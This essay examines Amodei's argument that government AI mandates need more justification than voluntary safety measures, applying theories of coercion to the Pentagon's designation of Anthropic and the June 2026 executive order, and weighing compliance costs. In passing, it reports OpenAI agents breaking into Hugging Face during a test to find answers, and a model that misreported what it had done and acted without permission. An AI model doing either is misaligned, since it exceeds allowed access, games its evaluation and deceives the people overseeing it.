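# Government Mandates and Voluntary Measures on AI Risk: Why Compulsion Needs a Stronger Justification

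## The argument that mandates need more justification than voluntary measures

Companies can adopt safety measures for advanced artificial intelligence voluntarily, or the law can require them. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced a voluntary measure on 30 November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The company would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen the model's security and its alignment, meaning how well its behavior matches what people intend. No law required the delay, and WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no specific incident prompted it. Amodei's essay also outlined a law for all the leading AI companies. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* describes one element as a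 possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a powerful new model to build a more advanced successor.

Anthropic's delay is a voluntary measure, a safety step that a company chooses to take and can decline or stop without legal penalty. OpenAI took another in September 2026, when it shelved the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reported that the model had fallen short of the company's own standards in internal tests. The 60-to-90-day wait in the proposed law would be a mandate, a legal requirement or prohibition that carries penalties and binds everyone in its scope whether or not they agree. A company under that law would have to wait even if all its engineers thought the wait pointless.

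In January 2026, Amodei argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* that mandates differ in character from voluntary measures and call for more care. The argument bears on the Frontier Act, a bill that two members of the US House introduced in July 2026 with four cosponsors. The bill would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A company that refused to comply could face civil or criminal penalties, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

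The companies in question are frontier developers, those that train the most capable general AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Laws need a more precise definition. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act leave out companies with under $500 million in annual revenue. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, a framework that Anthropic published in June 2026 would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

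The two dangers at issue are misuse and loss of control. Misuse means that somebody uses a model to break into computer systems, or to get step-by-step help making and releasing a biological weapon. AI-led cyberattacks had happened by January 2026, some of them for state espionage, while biological attacks using AI were still a forecast. Loss of control means that an AI system pursues ends nobody gave it. In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking skill, a group of OpenAI's AI agents worked together to break into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, because they believed some of the test's answers were there. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, conceded that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable but equally misaligned group could take over the entire internet with a network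 of hijacked machines. People dispute this kind of extrapolation, even though the incident itself is on record.

### What Amodei wrote in January 2026

The essay came out on 26 January. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than for its warnings. The argument appears in two passages of the essay.

The first comes near the start, among the ground rules for talking about AI risk, one of which is to intervene "as surgically as possible". Amodei writes that voluntary steps by companies are a "no-brainer". Government action will also be necessary to some extent, he argues, but it can destroy economic value or coerce unwilling actors who doubt the risks, "and there is some chance they are right!" Regulation also often backfires, especially when a technology is changing fast. Rules should therefore avoid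 collateral damage, be as simple as possible and impose the least burden that gets the job done. He sees a decent chance that much stronger action will one day be warranted, but that would require stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than existed in January, and enough detail about the danger to write rules that might work.

The second passage is about loss of control, which the essay calls autonomy risk. A credible risk is enough for Anthropic to accept "quite significant costs" voluntarily. But regulation forces a wide range of others to bear costs too, and many of them doubt that the risk is real or that AI will ever be powerful enough to pose it. Amodei thinks they are mistaken, but he still advises pragmatism about how much opposition to expect and about the dangers of overreach.

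The passages are similar, but they give different reasons why the doubters matter. In the first, the doubters matter because they might be right. In the second, Amodei thinks they are wrong, but they matter because they will resist. Only the second reason depends on the doubters having political power.

Sceptics here are people who doubt that a given AI risk is real, or that it is large or near enough to justify a given rule. Their views can have little in common. WLRN quotes President Trump calling the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". An engineer who takes loss of control seriously but thinks a 90-day wait would do nothing about it is also a sceptic about that rule.

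Amodei runs a company that these laws would bind, so he is not a neutral party, but it is less clear whether lighter or heavier rules would serve his interest. Lighter rules would save Anthropic money, while heavier ones might protect it from competition. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that heavier rules would protect it because young competitors could not afford to comply. Trump assumed the reverse, that strong regulation would bankrupt the industry's leaders. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted Amodei's point that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, then observed that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Because Amodei's interest could favour either light or heavy rules, it does not show whether his argument is sound. It is a good reason to examine the argument closely and to be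 cautious about facts that only Anthropic can attest to.

### The argument in six premises

Put in order, the two passages come to this:

1. The cost of a voluntary measure falls first on the company that chose it.
2. A mandate can destroy economic value.
3. A mandate binds people who reject its rationale.
4. Those people may be right.
5. Rules often misfire, which is to say that they impose their cost without reducing the risk that prompted them.
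6. Overreach provokes backlash.

On this argument, a mandate needs stronger evidence and a more specific account of the danger than a voluntary measure does. It must also impose no more burden than its aim requires.

Anthropic's spending is the main evidence for premise 1. The company runs classifiers, programs that detect and block output related to biological weapons, and on some models they account for close to 5% of the cost of serving users. Amodei says they cut into the company's margins. Anthropic also publishes safety reports, often hundreds of pages long, which take effort that could have gone into the product. These figures come from Anthropic and outsiders can't easily check them, though they are plausible.

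The premise needs the word "first" because a voluntary measure can also burden outsiders who had no say in it. The American Conservative recounts that Hugging Face could not get help from Claude while dealing with the July attack, because Anthropic's guardrails restrict broad questions about cybersecurity. Hugging Face turned instead to GLM, a freely available model. If a law had required the same guardrail on every model, Hugging Face would not have had that alternative. The premise therefore survives in a weaker form. Outsiders do bear some of the burden of a voluntary measure, but they can usually avoid it.

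A voluntary measure also doesn't always look like a sacrifice. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day Amodei announced the six-week delay, WPXI reports. The jump suggests that the delay didn't trouble investors much, though it doesn't measure what the delay cost, because the stock had been trading for only eleven days and the essay contained plenty of other news.

Premise 2 is true of voluntary measures as well. Computing power used for a classifier can't be used for anything else, whether a company chose to run the classifier or a law required it. But a mistaken mandate affects more companies than a mistaken voluntary measure. If Anthropic's delay turns out to be useless, Anthropic loses six weeks while its rivals carry on, and their experience may show that the delay was unnecessary. If a law imposes a useless delay, every company it covers loses the time, and none of them can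 serve as a comparison.

Premises 3 and 4 are separate claims, though they look like a single thought in Amodei's sentence. Premise 4, that the sceptics may be right, is a factual claim about how AI will develop. Amodei accepts that AI may not advance as fast as he expects and that, even if it does, some or all of the dangers may never appear. Premise 3 concerns a moral question, whether it is objectionable to bind someone who rejects the reasons for a rule. That question would remain even if the sceptics were certainly wrong, because a person with a mistaken view of biological risk who must obey a rule about it is still acting against their own judgement. Someone could accept premise 4 however much or little they think this matters.

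Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of safety rules the company wrote for itself, has sometimes misfired, drawing lines that later looked silly. Such misjudgements seem about as likely in a company's rules as in a law, but Amodei argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a company can rewrite its own framework much more easily than a legislature can change a law. Backlash would also make later, better safety laws harder to pass.

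None of the six premises implies that mandates are wrong, and Amodei has never drawn that conclusion. In the January essay, he writes of loss of control that "the only solution is legislation", because some companies behave badly and the worst of them can endanger everybody however careful the best are. The same reasoning applies to the classifiers, since nothing obliges a company to keep them and each could cut its costs by dropping them. Anthropic had by then supported SB 53 and the RAISE Act, transparency laws that require developers to publish safety practices and report incidents but don't set how safe a model must be. By June 2026 Amodei wanted more, including mandatory testing and a government power to block a model's release. He held to the same principle but thought the evidence had changed, chiefly because an Anthropic model called Claude Mythos Preview had shown that frontier models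 pose real risks to cybersecurity.

In September Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, outsiders with an employee's access who check a company's safety practices, and called on governments to require the same of other frontier developers. His essay, as quoted in The American Conservative, recommends regulation because it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". In January he had treated coercion of the unwilling as the drawback of mandates, but here it is his reason for them. The two positions are consistent, because a law that let sceptics opt out would burden them less but would also miss the companies that worried him most. Better drafting therefore cannot remove the drawback in premise 3 without also losing the benefit.

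### Three readings of "higher justification"

"Mandates need more justification" can mean at least three things, and a rule may pass on one reading and fail on another.

More justification may mean more evidence, so that a company may act on a hunch about its own product, while a legislature has to wait until the danger is better established. Most of what Amodei says fits this reading. In the January essay, he wrote that the time for targeted legislation on biological weapons might be approaching, because companies were learning what the risk looked like and what it was reasonable to require. For loss of control, which he thought could at worst destroy humanity, he asked only for transparency to begin with. He would therefore apply the firmer rule first to the danger that is better understood, even though the other could do more harm.

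"More justification" may instead mean a larger expected benefit, to outweigh a larger cost. Suppose that five companies each lose the same amount from a six-week delay, and that each delay reduces risk by the same amount. A law that covers all five costs five times as much as one company's voluntary delay and reduces risk by five times as much. The total benefit has to be larger, but the return on each dollar is the same, so on this reading mandates face no stricter test unless misfires and backlash cause losses that voluntary measures avoid. The test could even be easier for mandates to pass if the most careless company is the most dangerous one, because much of the benefit would then come from binding that company, which is the least likely to volunteer.

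The remaining possibility is that a mandate needs reasons the sceptic could accept. Political philosophers call this view public justification, and it holds that coercive laws must rest on reasons that all reasonable people bound by them could accept. A duty to publish test results might meet this standard. Someone who thinks loss of control is a fantasy could welcome it because, as Amodei points out, honest disclosure may turn up evidence that there is no danger. A speed limit on AI systems that build their successors is harder to defend to that person, because its main rationale is the danger they deny. Amodei does not commit himself to this standard. His remedy for disagreement is ordinary democratic persuasion. Those who believe in the risks make their case to their fellow citizens, and they can win a majority without convincing the sceptics.

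The evidence reading is the closest to his text, but it is incomplete. The sceptics are just as likely to be right whether Anthropic delays by itself or a law makes everyone delay, so something else must explain why a law needs more evidence. Perhaps a mistake in law is bigger and harder to undo, in which case the question is one of costs and benefits. Or perhaps the reason is that Anthropic agreed to risk its own money and the sceptic did not, and then it is hard to avoid asking what the sceptic could reasonably accept.

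## What makes a measure voluntary or coercive

In extreme cases, it is easy to tell whether a company has agreed to a safety measure. Anthropic agreed to its own six-week delay, while a company that stops work because its executives would otherwise go to prison has not agreed to stop. Much of what the US government did about frontier AI in 2026 fell between these extremes, including an executive order inviting companies to submit their models, a demand during a contract dispute, and a reported request from an intelligence agency. Classifying these cases requires an account of what coercion is, and philosophers have offered several.

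### Threats, offers and the baseline

The modern discussion starts with a 1969 essay by Robert Nozick. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* gives a simplified version of his conditions. One party, P, coerces another, Q, if and only if:

- P aims to keep Q from doing some action.
- P tells Q that doing it will bring a consequence, one that would make the action less attractive to Q than holding back.
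- Q finds this credible.
- Q holds back, partly to make the consequence less likely.

If a law bans the release of untested models and fines violators, the state coerces a company that tests its model partly to avoid the fine. It does not coerce a rival that would have run the same tests anyway, even though the law binds both companies.

Ordinary trade has the same structure, however. A salesman will provide a holiday if the customer pays, and won't if she doesn't. A robber will leave a passer-by alone if she hands over her purse, and will hurt her if she doesn't. The usual test compares the outcome the recipient likes less with what would have happened without the proposal, which philosophers call the baseline. A customer who doesn't pay goes without a holiday, as she would have anyway, so the salesman has made an offer. A passer-by who refuses is hurt when she otherwise wouldn't have been,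 so the robber has made a threat. On the dominant view, threats can coerce but offers cannot.

The difficulty is choosing the baseline. Nozick described it as the normal or expected course of events, but "normal" can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen. He imagined a slave owner who regularly beats a slave and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave does something for him. The proposal counts as an offer if the baseline is what usually happens, which seems wrong because the owner should not be beating the slave at all. Nozick's solution was to use whichever baseline the recipient would prefer when the two differ.

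Alan Wertheimer, whose 1987 book is the standard starting point for current work, used a moral baseline. In his account, a proposal is a threat if the proposer will make the recipient worse off than they ought to be, which often means violating their rights. The proposal is coercive only if the recipient also has no reasonable choice but to give in, so a wrongful but trivial threat isn't coercive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* adds that Wertheimer allowed the baseline to vary with what is at issue, but thought that questions about wrongful coercion need the moral one.

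William Edmundson pointed out that a just law would not be coercive under the moral baseline, because if the state is justified in punishing wrongdoers, its threat to punish them doesn't make them worse off than they ought to be. Wertheimer and others see no problem in calling some coercion justified. But if Edmundson is right, we have to know whether an AI law is just before we can say whether it coerces anybody. The moral baseline therefore doesn't help with Amodei's argument, in which a law needs justification because it is coercive.

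An older tradition avoids this problem by looking at the coercer's power instead of the target's choices. Scott Anderson, drawing on J. R. Lucas, ties coercion to the ability to use force, violence or threats of them to enforce a decision about what someone else will do. On this view, state enforcement is coercive even when nobody resists. For example, if a bouncer is able to remove a customer from a bar against her will, and she walks out when he threatens to do so, her exit is arguably no more voluntary than if he had carried her. Anderson's account therefore covers the company that would have tested its model anyway, which Nozick's leaves out. It fits less well when the government's leverage comes from its budget, because a large customer can hurt a supplier without using force.

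### Four tests

These theories disagree, but they point to features of a measure that people can check without first settling the philosophy.

- *Who decides?* A measure is more voluntary the more the company that carries it out also chose it. Being bound is not the same as being unwilling, though. Someone may support a law that coerces them because it also coerces everyone else, or because it gives others a reason to trust them. Amodei's support for laws that would bind Anthropic looks like an example.
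- *Who pays?* No theory of coercion includes this test. It comes from Amodei's premise that the cost of a voluntary measure falls first on the company that chose it. It belongs here because people who spend other people's money have more to justify than people who spend their own.
- *What does refusal cost?* The comparison is with what would have happened if nobody had made the demand, and only costs that somebody imposes in response to the refusal count. Wertheimer's second condition matters too, since a penalty that would ruin one company may be a nuisance to another.
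- *Can one leave later?* Blain Neufeld contrasts the state with religious and cultural institutions. Members can reject a church's authority, but they can hardly exempt themselves from the state's jurisdiction.

The refusal test's baseline is what would otherwise have happened, so nobody has to decide in advance whether a penalty is deserved. The test would give the wrong answer about the slave owner, but that matters less here because none of the cases below involves an official offering to stop a wrong he was already committing.

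### OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October 2026. According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes failing to disclose accurately what it had or hadn't done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model was also less prone to "laziness" when a task became difficult. The company had to weigh the model's greater persistence against the risk of unauthorized behavior.

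On all four tests this was a voluntary measure. OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and made the decision. It gave up the revenue, although customers who would have wanted the model also lost something. The reports mention no official who asked for the decision and no penalty for deciding otherwise. OpenAI was also free to change its mind, as it had done with an earlier measure that summer. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks. It held back certain larger runs of reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for longer. On 28 August it restarted the large run it had paused, under new safety and security requirements.

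OpenAI's pause also did not bind anyone else. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced a pause in August, days after Anthropic insisted its own safeguards were strong enough that it did not need to slow down.

Public opinion may still have influenced OpenAI. Both companies were preparing to sell shares, and in September Amodei had called on the whole industry to slow down. John Stuart Mill would have taken such pressure seriously, since he thought stigma could be as effective as law. Most philosophers now use "coercion" more narrowly and exclude mere disapproval. The narrower use seems right here, because companies consider what customers and investors will think when they make nearly every large decision.

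### An invitation from the government

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", which set up pre-release testing that developers may decline. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models*, agencies were to design a process through which a developer could give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, so that the government could conduct a cybersecurity review. A separate clause rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

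The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* reports that an earlier draft of the order proposed 90 days of mandatory testing. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026), Trump had planned to sign a version on 21 May but decided against it at the last moment because he worried it would hinder American competitiveness.

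Under the signed order, the company decides whether to take part, bears the cost of any delay and faces no stated penalty for declining. Supporters of mandatory review plainly didn't think the order required it. In Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026), Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the order and asked Congress to make its protections mandatory.

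Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), another law firm, was less sure that the order would remain voluntary, and raised the possibility that the government would use its early access to impose "soft mandates". Tom's Hardware expected criticism of the provision on trusted partners because it involves officials in a company's choice of who gets its strongest model first. On Nozick's account, coercion requires a communicated threat, and the order contains none. But a company can guess at an unstated consequence from how the government has treated companies that refused it before, and by June 2026 developers had a recent example.

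### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic held a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and was the first frontier developer to put models on classified government networks. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the company refused to allow two uses of Claude: mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Both limits were voluntary.

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, directed his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Amodei and demanded that Anthropic accept the term by the 27th. Anthropic refused on the 26th. The next day Hegseth and Trump announced on social media that they intended to remove the company from the federal supply chain, and on 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude posed a significant supply chain risk. The department then ordered Anthropic's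 products removed from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in work for the department. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes these dates from a later court opinion.

If the Pentagon had ended the dispute only by taking its business elsewhere, the case would look like hard bargaining. The department had no general duty to buy Claude, and a seller that loses a customer over the terms of sale is roughly where it would be if the customer had never come. But designating Anthropic a supply chain risk also restricted its dealings with other companies. Defense contractors could no longer use Claude in their Pentagon work, whatever they might have agreed with Anthropic.

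Anthropic executives expected lost sales and damage to the company's name to run into billions of dollars, CGTN (2026) reported. In April the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the designation but thought Anthropic would likely "suffer some irreparable harm" during the case, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). By September the court was more sceptical about the damage, noting that Anthropic's valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion since the exclusion.

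The penalty was heavy but Anthropic could survive it, and theories of coercion give different answers about such a case. On Nozick's account, coercion requires the target to give in, so the Pentagon at most attempted it. On Wertheimer's, Anthropic's ability to bear the penalty for refusing suggests that it had a reasonable alternative and so was not coerced. Anderson's approach depends only on whether the government used its power to enforce a decision, not on how the target responds. His approach seems the most useful for judging what officials may do, because a poorer company facing the same demand might have had to accept it.

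The courts have divided on the separate question of whether the penalty was rightful. The government had issued two designations under two statutes, and in August Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that she found the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights, and said that invoking national security is no "blank check" to punish critics. On 25 September the Washington court upheld the other designation, two to one. The relevant statute covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product, and the majority held that training restrictions into Claude counted, whatever Anthropic's motives. The majority also found that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term, not the company's opinions on AI safety.

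The majority also took seriously the Pentagon's practical worry that Anthropic could enforce its restrictions through training, so a defense system that relied on Claude might fail to act as commanders expected. Judge Karen Henderson, in dissent, thought Congress had been concerned with threats such as foreign sabotage. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes her warning that a contractor would now have to agree to the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat". If she is right, the next company faces a clearer threat than Anthropic did, because everybody now knows the consequence of refusing.

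On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Anyone using a moral baseline may have to wait for the outcome of the litigation before saying whether the Pentagon coerced Anthropic.

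The four tests already indicate that the designation was coercive. Anthropic could say no, but the government chose both the demand and the consequence. Refusal was expensive, and the burden spread to third parties. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to trace their direct and indirect uses of Claude and answer requests to certify that they have none. Some may drop Anthropic entirely, because it isn't clear whether the ban covers, say, an accounting tool that runs on Claude. Anthropic could not end the designation by walking away from the contract.

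Amodei's argument is about governments that impose safety measures, whereas the Pentagon applied pressure against one. Seventeen former national security officials told the court in October that no company can keep a promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes may lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Voluntary measures also need some protection from the state, at least where the state is a customer.

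### Contract conditions and requests

Most conditions on government contracts are milder. A buyer who specifies what it will pay for is making an offer. The condition becomes more coercive as it reaches further beyond the work under contract and as the seller depends more on the buyer. Joan McGregor, who thinks talk of baselines neglects power, argues that using a strong bargaining position can itself be coercive. This happens when the weaker party has no alternative and the stronger party exploits its influence over whether the weaker one suffers serious harm.

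If the federal government bought only AI models that had been tested before release, a frontier developer with millions of private customers could refuse the testing and stay in business. For a small company that sells only to the military, the same rule would be close to a mandate.

The reported request from the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, was not based on a contract. In December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic said they had found weaknesses in cryptographic protocols and had told the government. According to The New York Times, the agency asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, a summary of a German report, describes a narrower request that the companies do such research only in tightly defined teams that coordinate with the agency.

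They seem to have declined at least the broader version. Gulf News' *OpenAI and Anthropic uncover encryption flaws* reports that they appeared to confirm they were continuing their tests. In a joint statement, they argued that slowing legitimate research would not keep adversaries from making similar discoveries.

Based on what is public, this was a request. The companies decided for themselves, and no penalty has been reported. But the NSA is part of the department that had blacklisted Anthropic nine months earlier, so Anthropic had more reason than most to wonder what might happen if it refused. The news is also only days old, and any consequences could take longer to appear.

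### How voluntary promises harden

A company that adopts a measure voluntarily may find it harder to drop than it expected. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, including by breaking their own published promises. Facebook settled such a case in 2011 over privacy promises it had made voluntarily, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the resulting order.

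An AI company that advertises a test it has stopped running could face similar trouble. It can still abandon the test, but it then has to stop advertising it. Lawyers therefore have a reason to prefer vague promises, since a pledge to "take safety seriously" gives a regulator little to enforce. California's SB 53 goes further and penalizes large developers that fail to follow their own published safety frameworks.

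Companies also adopt voluntary measures to head off a law. The American video game industry set up its age-rating board in 1994, after Senate hearings on violent games and while Congress was considering a bill to impose ratings. The industry chose its own system over one that legislators might write for it. On a moral baseline, the threat of legislation wasn't coercion, assuming the legislators were entitled to pass their bill. The industry also kept the freedom to revise its ratings without waiting for Congress.

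Developers could reason the same way about the June order and take part in the voluntary review so that the mandatory version doesn't return. This might not work, because if the reviews go smoothly, people who share Carson's view will be able to tell Congress that a mandatory review is practical.

### Coercion by degrees

The table scores eight instruments on the four tests. A score of 0 means a choice about as free as an ordinary business decision, and 3 means one as constrained as under a criminal ban. "Who pays" measures how far the cost spreads beyond those who chose the measure, not how large it is. The scores are rough judgements about typical cases.

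| Instrument | Who decides | Who pays | Cost of refusing | Leaving later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Private policy | 0: company | 0: mainly the company | 0: none | 0: at will |
| Government request or invitation | 1: company, after officials ask | 0: mainly the company | 0–1: none stated | 0: at will |
| Published promise | 0: company | 0: mainly the company | 1: legal risk if broken | 1: after changing it openly |
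| Contract condition | 1: buyer proposes, seller accepts | 1: seller, perhaps its other customers | 1: the contract | 1: when the contract ends |
| Contract demand backed by a supply chain designation | 2: officials set demand and penalty | 2: company and contractors | 2: business with third parties | 2: when officials or a court lift it |
| Transparency law | 3: legislature | 3: everyone in scope | 1: civil fine | 3: repeal, or leaving its scope |
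| Mandatory pre-release testing | 3: legislature | 3: everyone in scope | 2: large fine or blocked release | 3: repeal, or leaving its scope |
| Criminal ban | 3: legislature | 3: everyone in scope | 3: prison | 3: repeal, or leaving its scope |

Adding up the rows would be a mistake, because a transparency law has a higher total than the supply chain designation even though breaking it may cost far less. Fines under SB 53 stop at $1 million per violation, while Anthropic's executives spoke of the designation costing billions. The law scores high because it covers everyone and is hard to leave. That matters to a sceptic who wants no part in it, but most companies could comply without much trouble.

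Philosophers disagree about how far anyone can measure coercion. Joel Feinberg suggested ways to calculate the "total coercive burden" that a threat places on its target. Andrew Lister doubts that there is a clear way to measure how much coercion a state's policies produce. His doubt is a good reason not to trust a single number, but we can still make simple comparisons, such as that a ban coerces a developer more than a duty to publish its safety practices does.

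If compulsion needs justification, stronger compulsion should need more of it. Amodei's distinction between voluntary measures and government action is too coarse to reflect these differences in degree. A light transparency law should need less justification than a ban on training, though both are mandates. Officials who can cost a company billions through a procurement decision should have to justify that decision about as well as they would a fine of that size, even though no statute sets such a fine.

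## The economic value a mandate can destroy

Anthropic's executives said that the Pentagon's designation could cost the company billions. The loss to the whole economy was probably much smaller, because a contractor that drops Claude will usually buy a competing model, and the competitor then earns most of the money Anthropic would have earned. Amodei's warning in January that government action can destroy economic value is about the loss to the whole economy, so an estimate of that loss has to leave out money that only moves from one company to another.

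### Value lost and value moved

A product's economic value is the most its users would pay for it, minus what it costs to supply. Users keep part of that value, which economists call consumer surplus, because they usually pay less than they would have been willing to. The company keeps the rest as profit.

Suppose a rule makes one developer withdraw a model that customers value at $100 million more than it costs to run. The customers switch to a rival's model, which is worth $90 million more than it costs. The developer may be ruined, but society loses only $10 million. If the rule makes every developer withdraw its model, customers have no substitute and society loses the full value. So a pause by five companies at once may cost society more than five times as much as a pause by one of them.

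A fine moves money from a company to the treasury, which can spend it, but compliance work uses up hours that lawyers and engineers could have spent on other things.

Only costs that companies would not have incurred anyway count against a mandate. Anthropic published long safety reports before any law required them, so a law requiring similar reports adds little to its costs, though it removes the freedom to stop. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the state AI bills that became law match what the industry already did, while the most demanding bills failed. The laws that passed therefore add less cost, but this also suggests that they changed less.

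### Compliance work

According to *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026), the European Commission estimated the cost of the EU's AI Act at €23,850 to €40,400 for each of certain "high-risk" systems in areas such as education, biometrics and critical infrastructure. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, so this estimate is of little use for judging the cost to frontier developers.

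The European Commission had a reason to keep its estimate of the AI Act's burden low, because it proposed the Act. It now also has a reason to make the burden look large, because it wants credit for reducing it. In *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025), the Commission promises savings of up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. The German AI association, KIBV (2026), which lobbies for AI companies, cites that figure as a sign of how serious the Act's problems are. But the savings come from changes to data, AI and cybersecurity law together, so the AI Act's share could be much smaller.

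KIBV also quotes a mid-sized company that spent "enormous resources" on staff and consultants without adding any real value to its product. This is good evidence that compliance is expensive but weaker evidence of waste, since a safety rule may protect people who don't buy the product without improving it for those who do.

Some of the European cost came from how the EU introduced its rules. The European Commission conceded that technical standards and guidance were late, and that such delays risked significantly raising compliance costs and slowing innovation. Companies were preparing for requirements that nobody had fully spelled out. In response, the EU postponed most of the high-risk rules to December 2027, and those for AI inside products such as toys to August 2028 (The Decoder, *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity*). *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) objects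 that the postponement only gained time. Postponement does save companies something by letting them put off the work, but it also penalizes those that prepared early.

The American estimates are rougher. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, concluded that compliance could cost billions of dollars across the economy. Rinehart writes for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank that generally favors free markets. The estimate drew on California's privacy rules and on regulations under an order by President Biden, both of which reach far more companies than the frontier laws do. According to AEI, California's figures for the privacy rules came from economists the state commissioned.

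Rinehart also tried the cheaper method of having several chatbots read a bill and estimate the hours needed to comply. For three earlier bills, the chatbots' estimates were often close to the official figures for initial costs but higher for later years. According to AEI, Rinehart then applied a similar method to New York's RAISE Act. One example of such an exercise, *New York RAISE Act Compliance Analysis*, posted on Claude's website, estimates that compliance would take 2,100 to 2,800 hours in the first year and 1,200 to 1,600 hours in each later year. Nobody has verified these numbers, and the chatbot that apparently wrote them belongs to a company subject to the law.

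The estimates are still useful for judging scale. At $300 an hour, the upper estimate for the first year comes to $840,000, which is under 0.2% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million. If the real figure were ten times higher, it would still be under 2%. For comparison, Anthropic's voluntary classifiers account for close to 5% of serving costs on some models.

Duplicate requirements raise compliance costs. The Future of Privacy Forum (2026), a think tank that compared the two state laws, points out that California allows 15 days to report a safety incident, while New York allows 72 hours from when a company reasonably believes one has occurred. A developer has to track both deadlines and may have to report the same incident twice. The second report probably adds little safety, so nearly all of this extra cost is wasted.

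### Delay

Delay can cost far more than paperwork does, though the loss may not appear in any company's accounts. Suppose that each new generation of models is worth an extra $1 billion a month to its users. Delaying one generation by two months would cost them $2 billion. The wait in Amodei's proposed law would apply to every generation, so the delays would add up. If each gap between generations grows by two months, the next three generations arrive two, four and six months late, for a total loss of $12 billion.

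These numbers are invented, and the assumptions exaggerate the loss. A developer could use the wait to collect data, fix bugs or build data centers, and the next model might arrive only a few weeks late. Some developers would have paused without a mandate. Still, the example shows why the length of a wait is a poor guide to its cost.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wants AI rules modeled on agencies such as the one that certifies aircraft. He also complains that a new drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory pipeline, partly because the system assumes that most candidates don't work or aren't safe, and he fears that a surge of AI-designed drugs will overwhelm it. These positions are compatible if, as he expects, AI is becoming more dangerous while drugs become safer and more predictable. But drug regulators didn't intend to be slow, and a testing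 agency for AI could develop the same backlog unless the law limits how long a review may take.

### Products that nobody builds

Some of the value a rule destroys is in products that never appear, so it is hard to measure. The best-known attempt, *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022), followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. It found that after the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect in May 2018, about a third of the available apps left the store and the rate at which new apps appeared fell by 47.2%.

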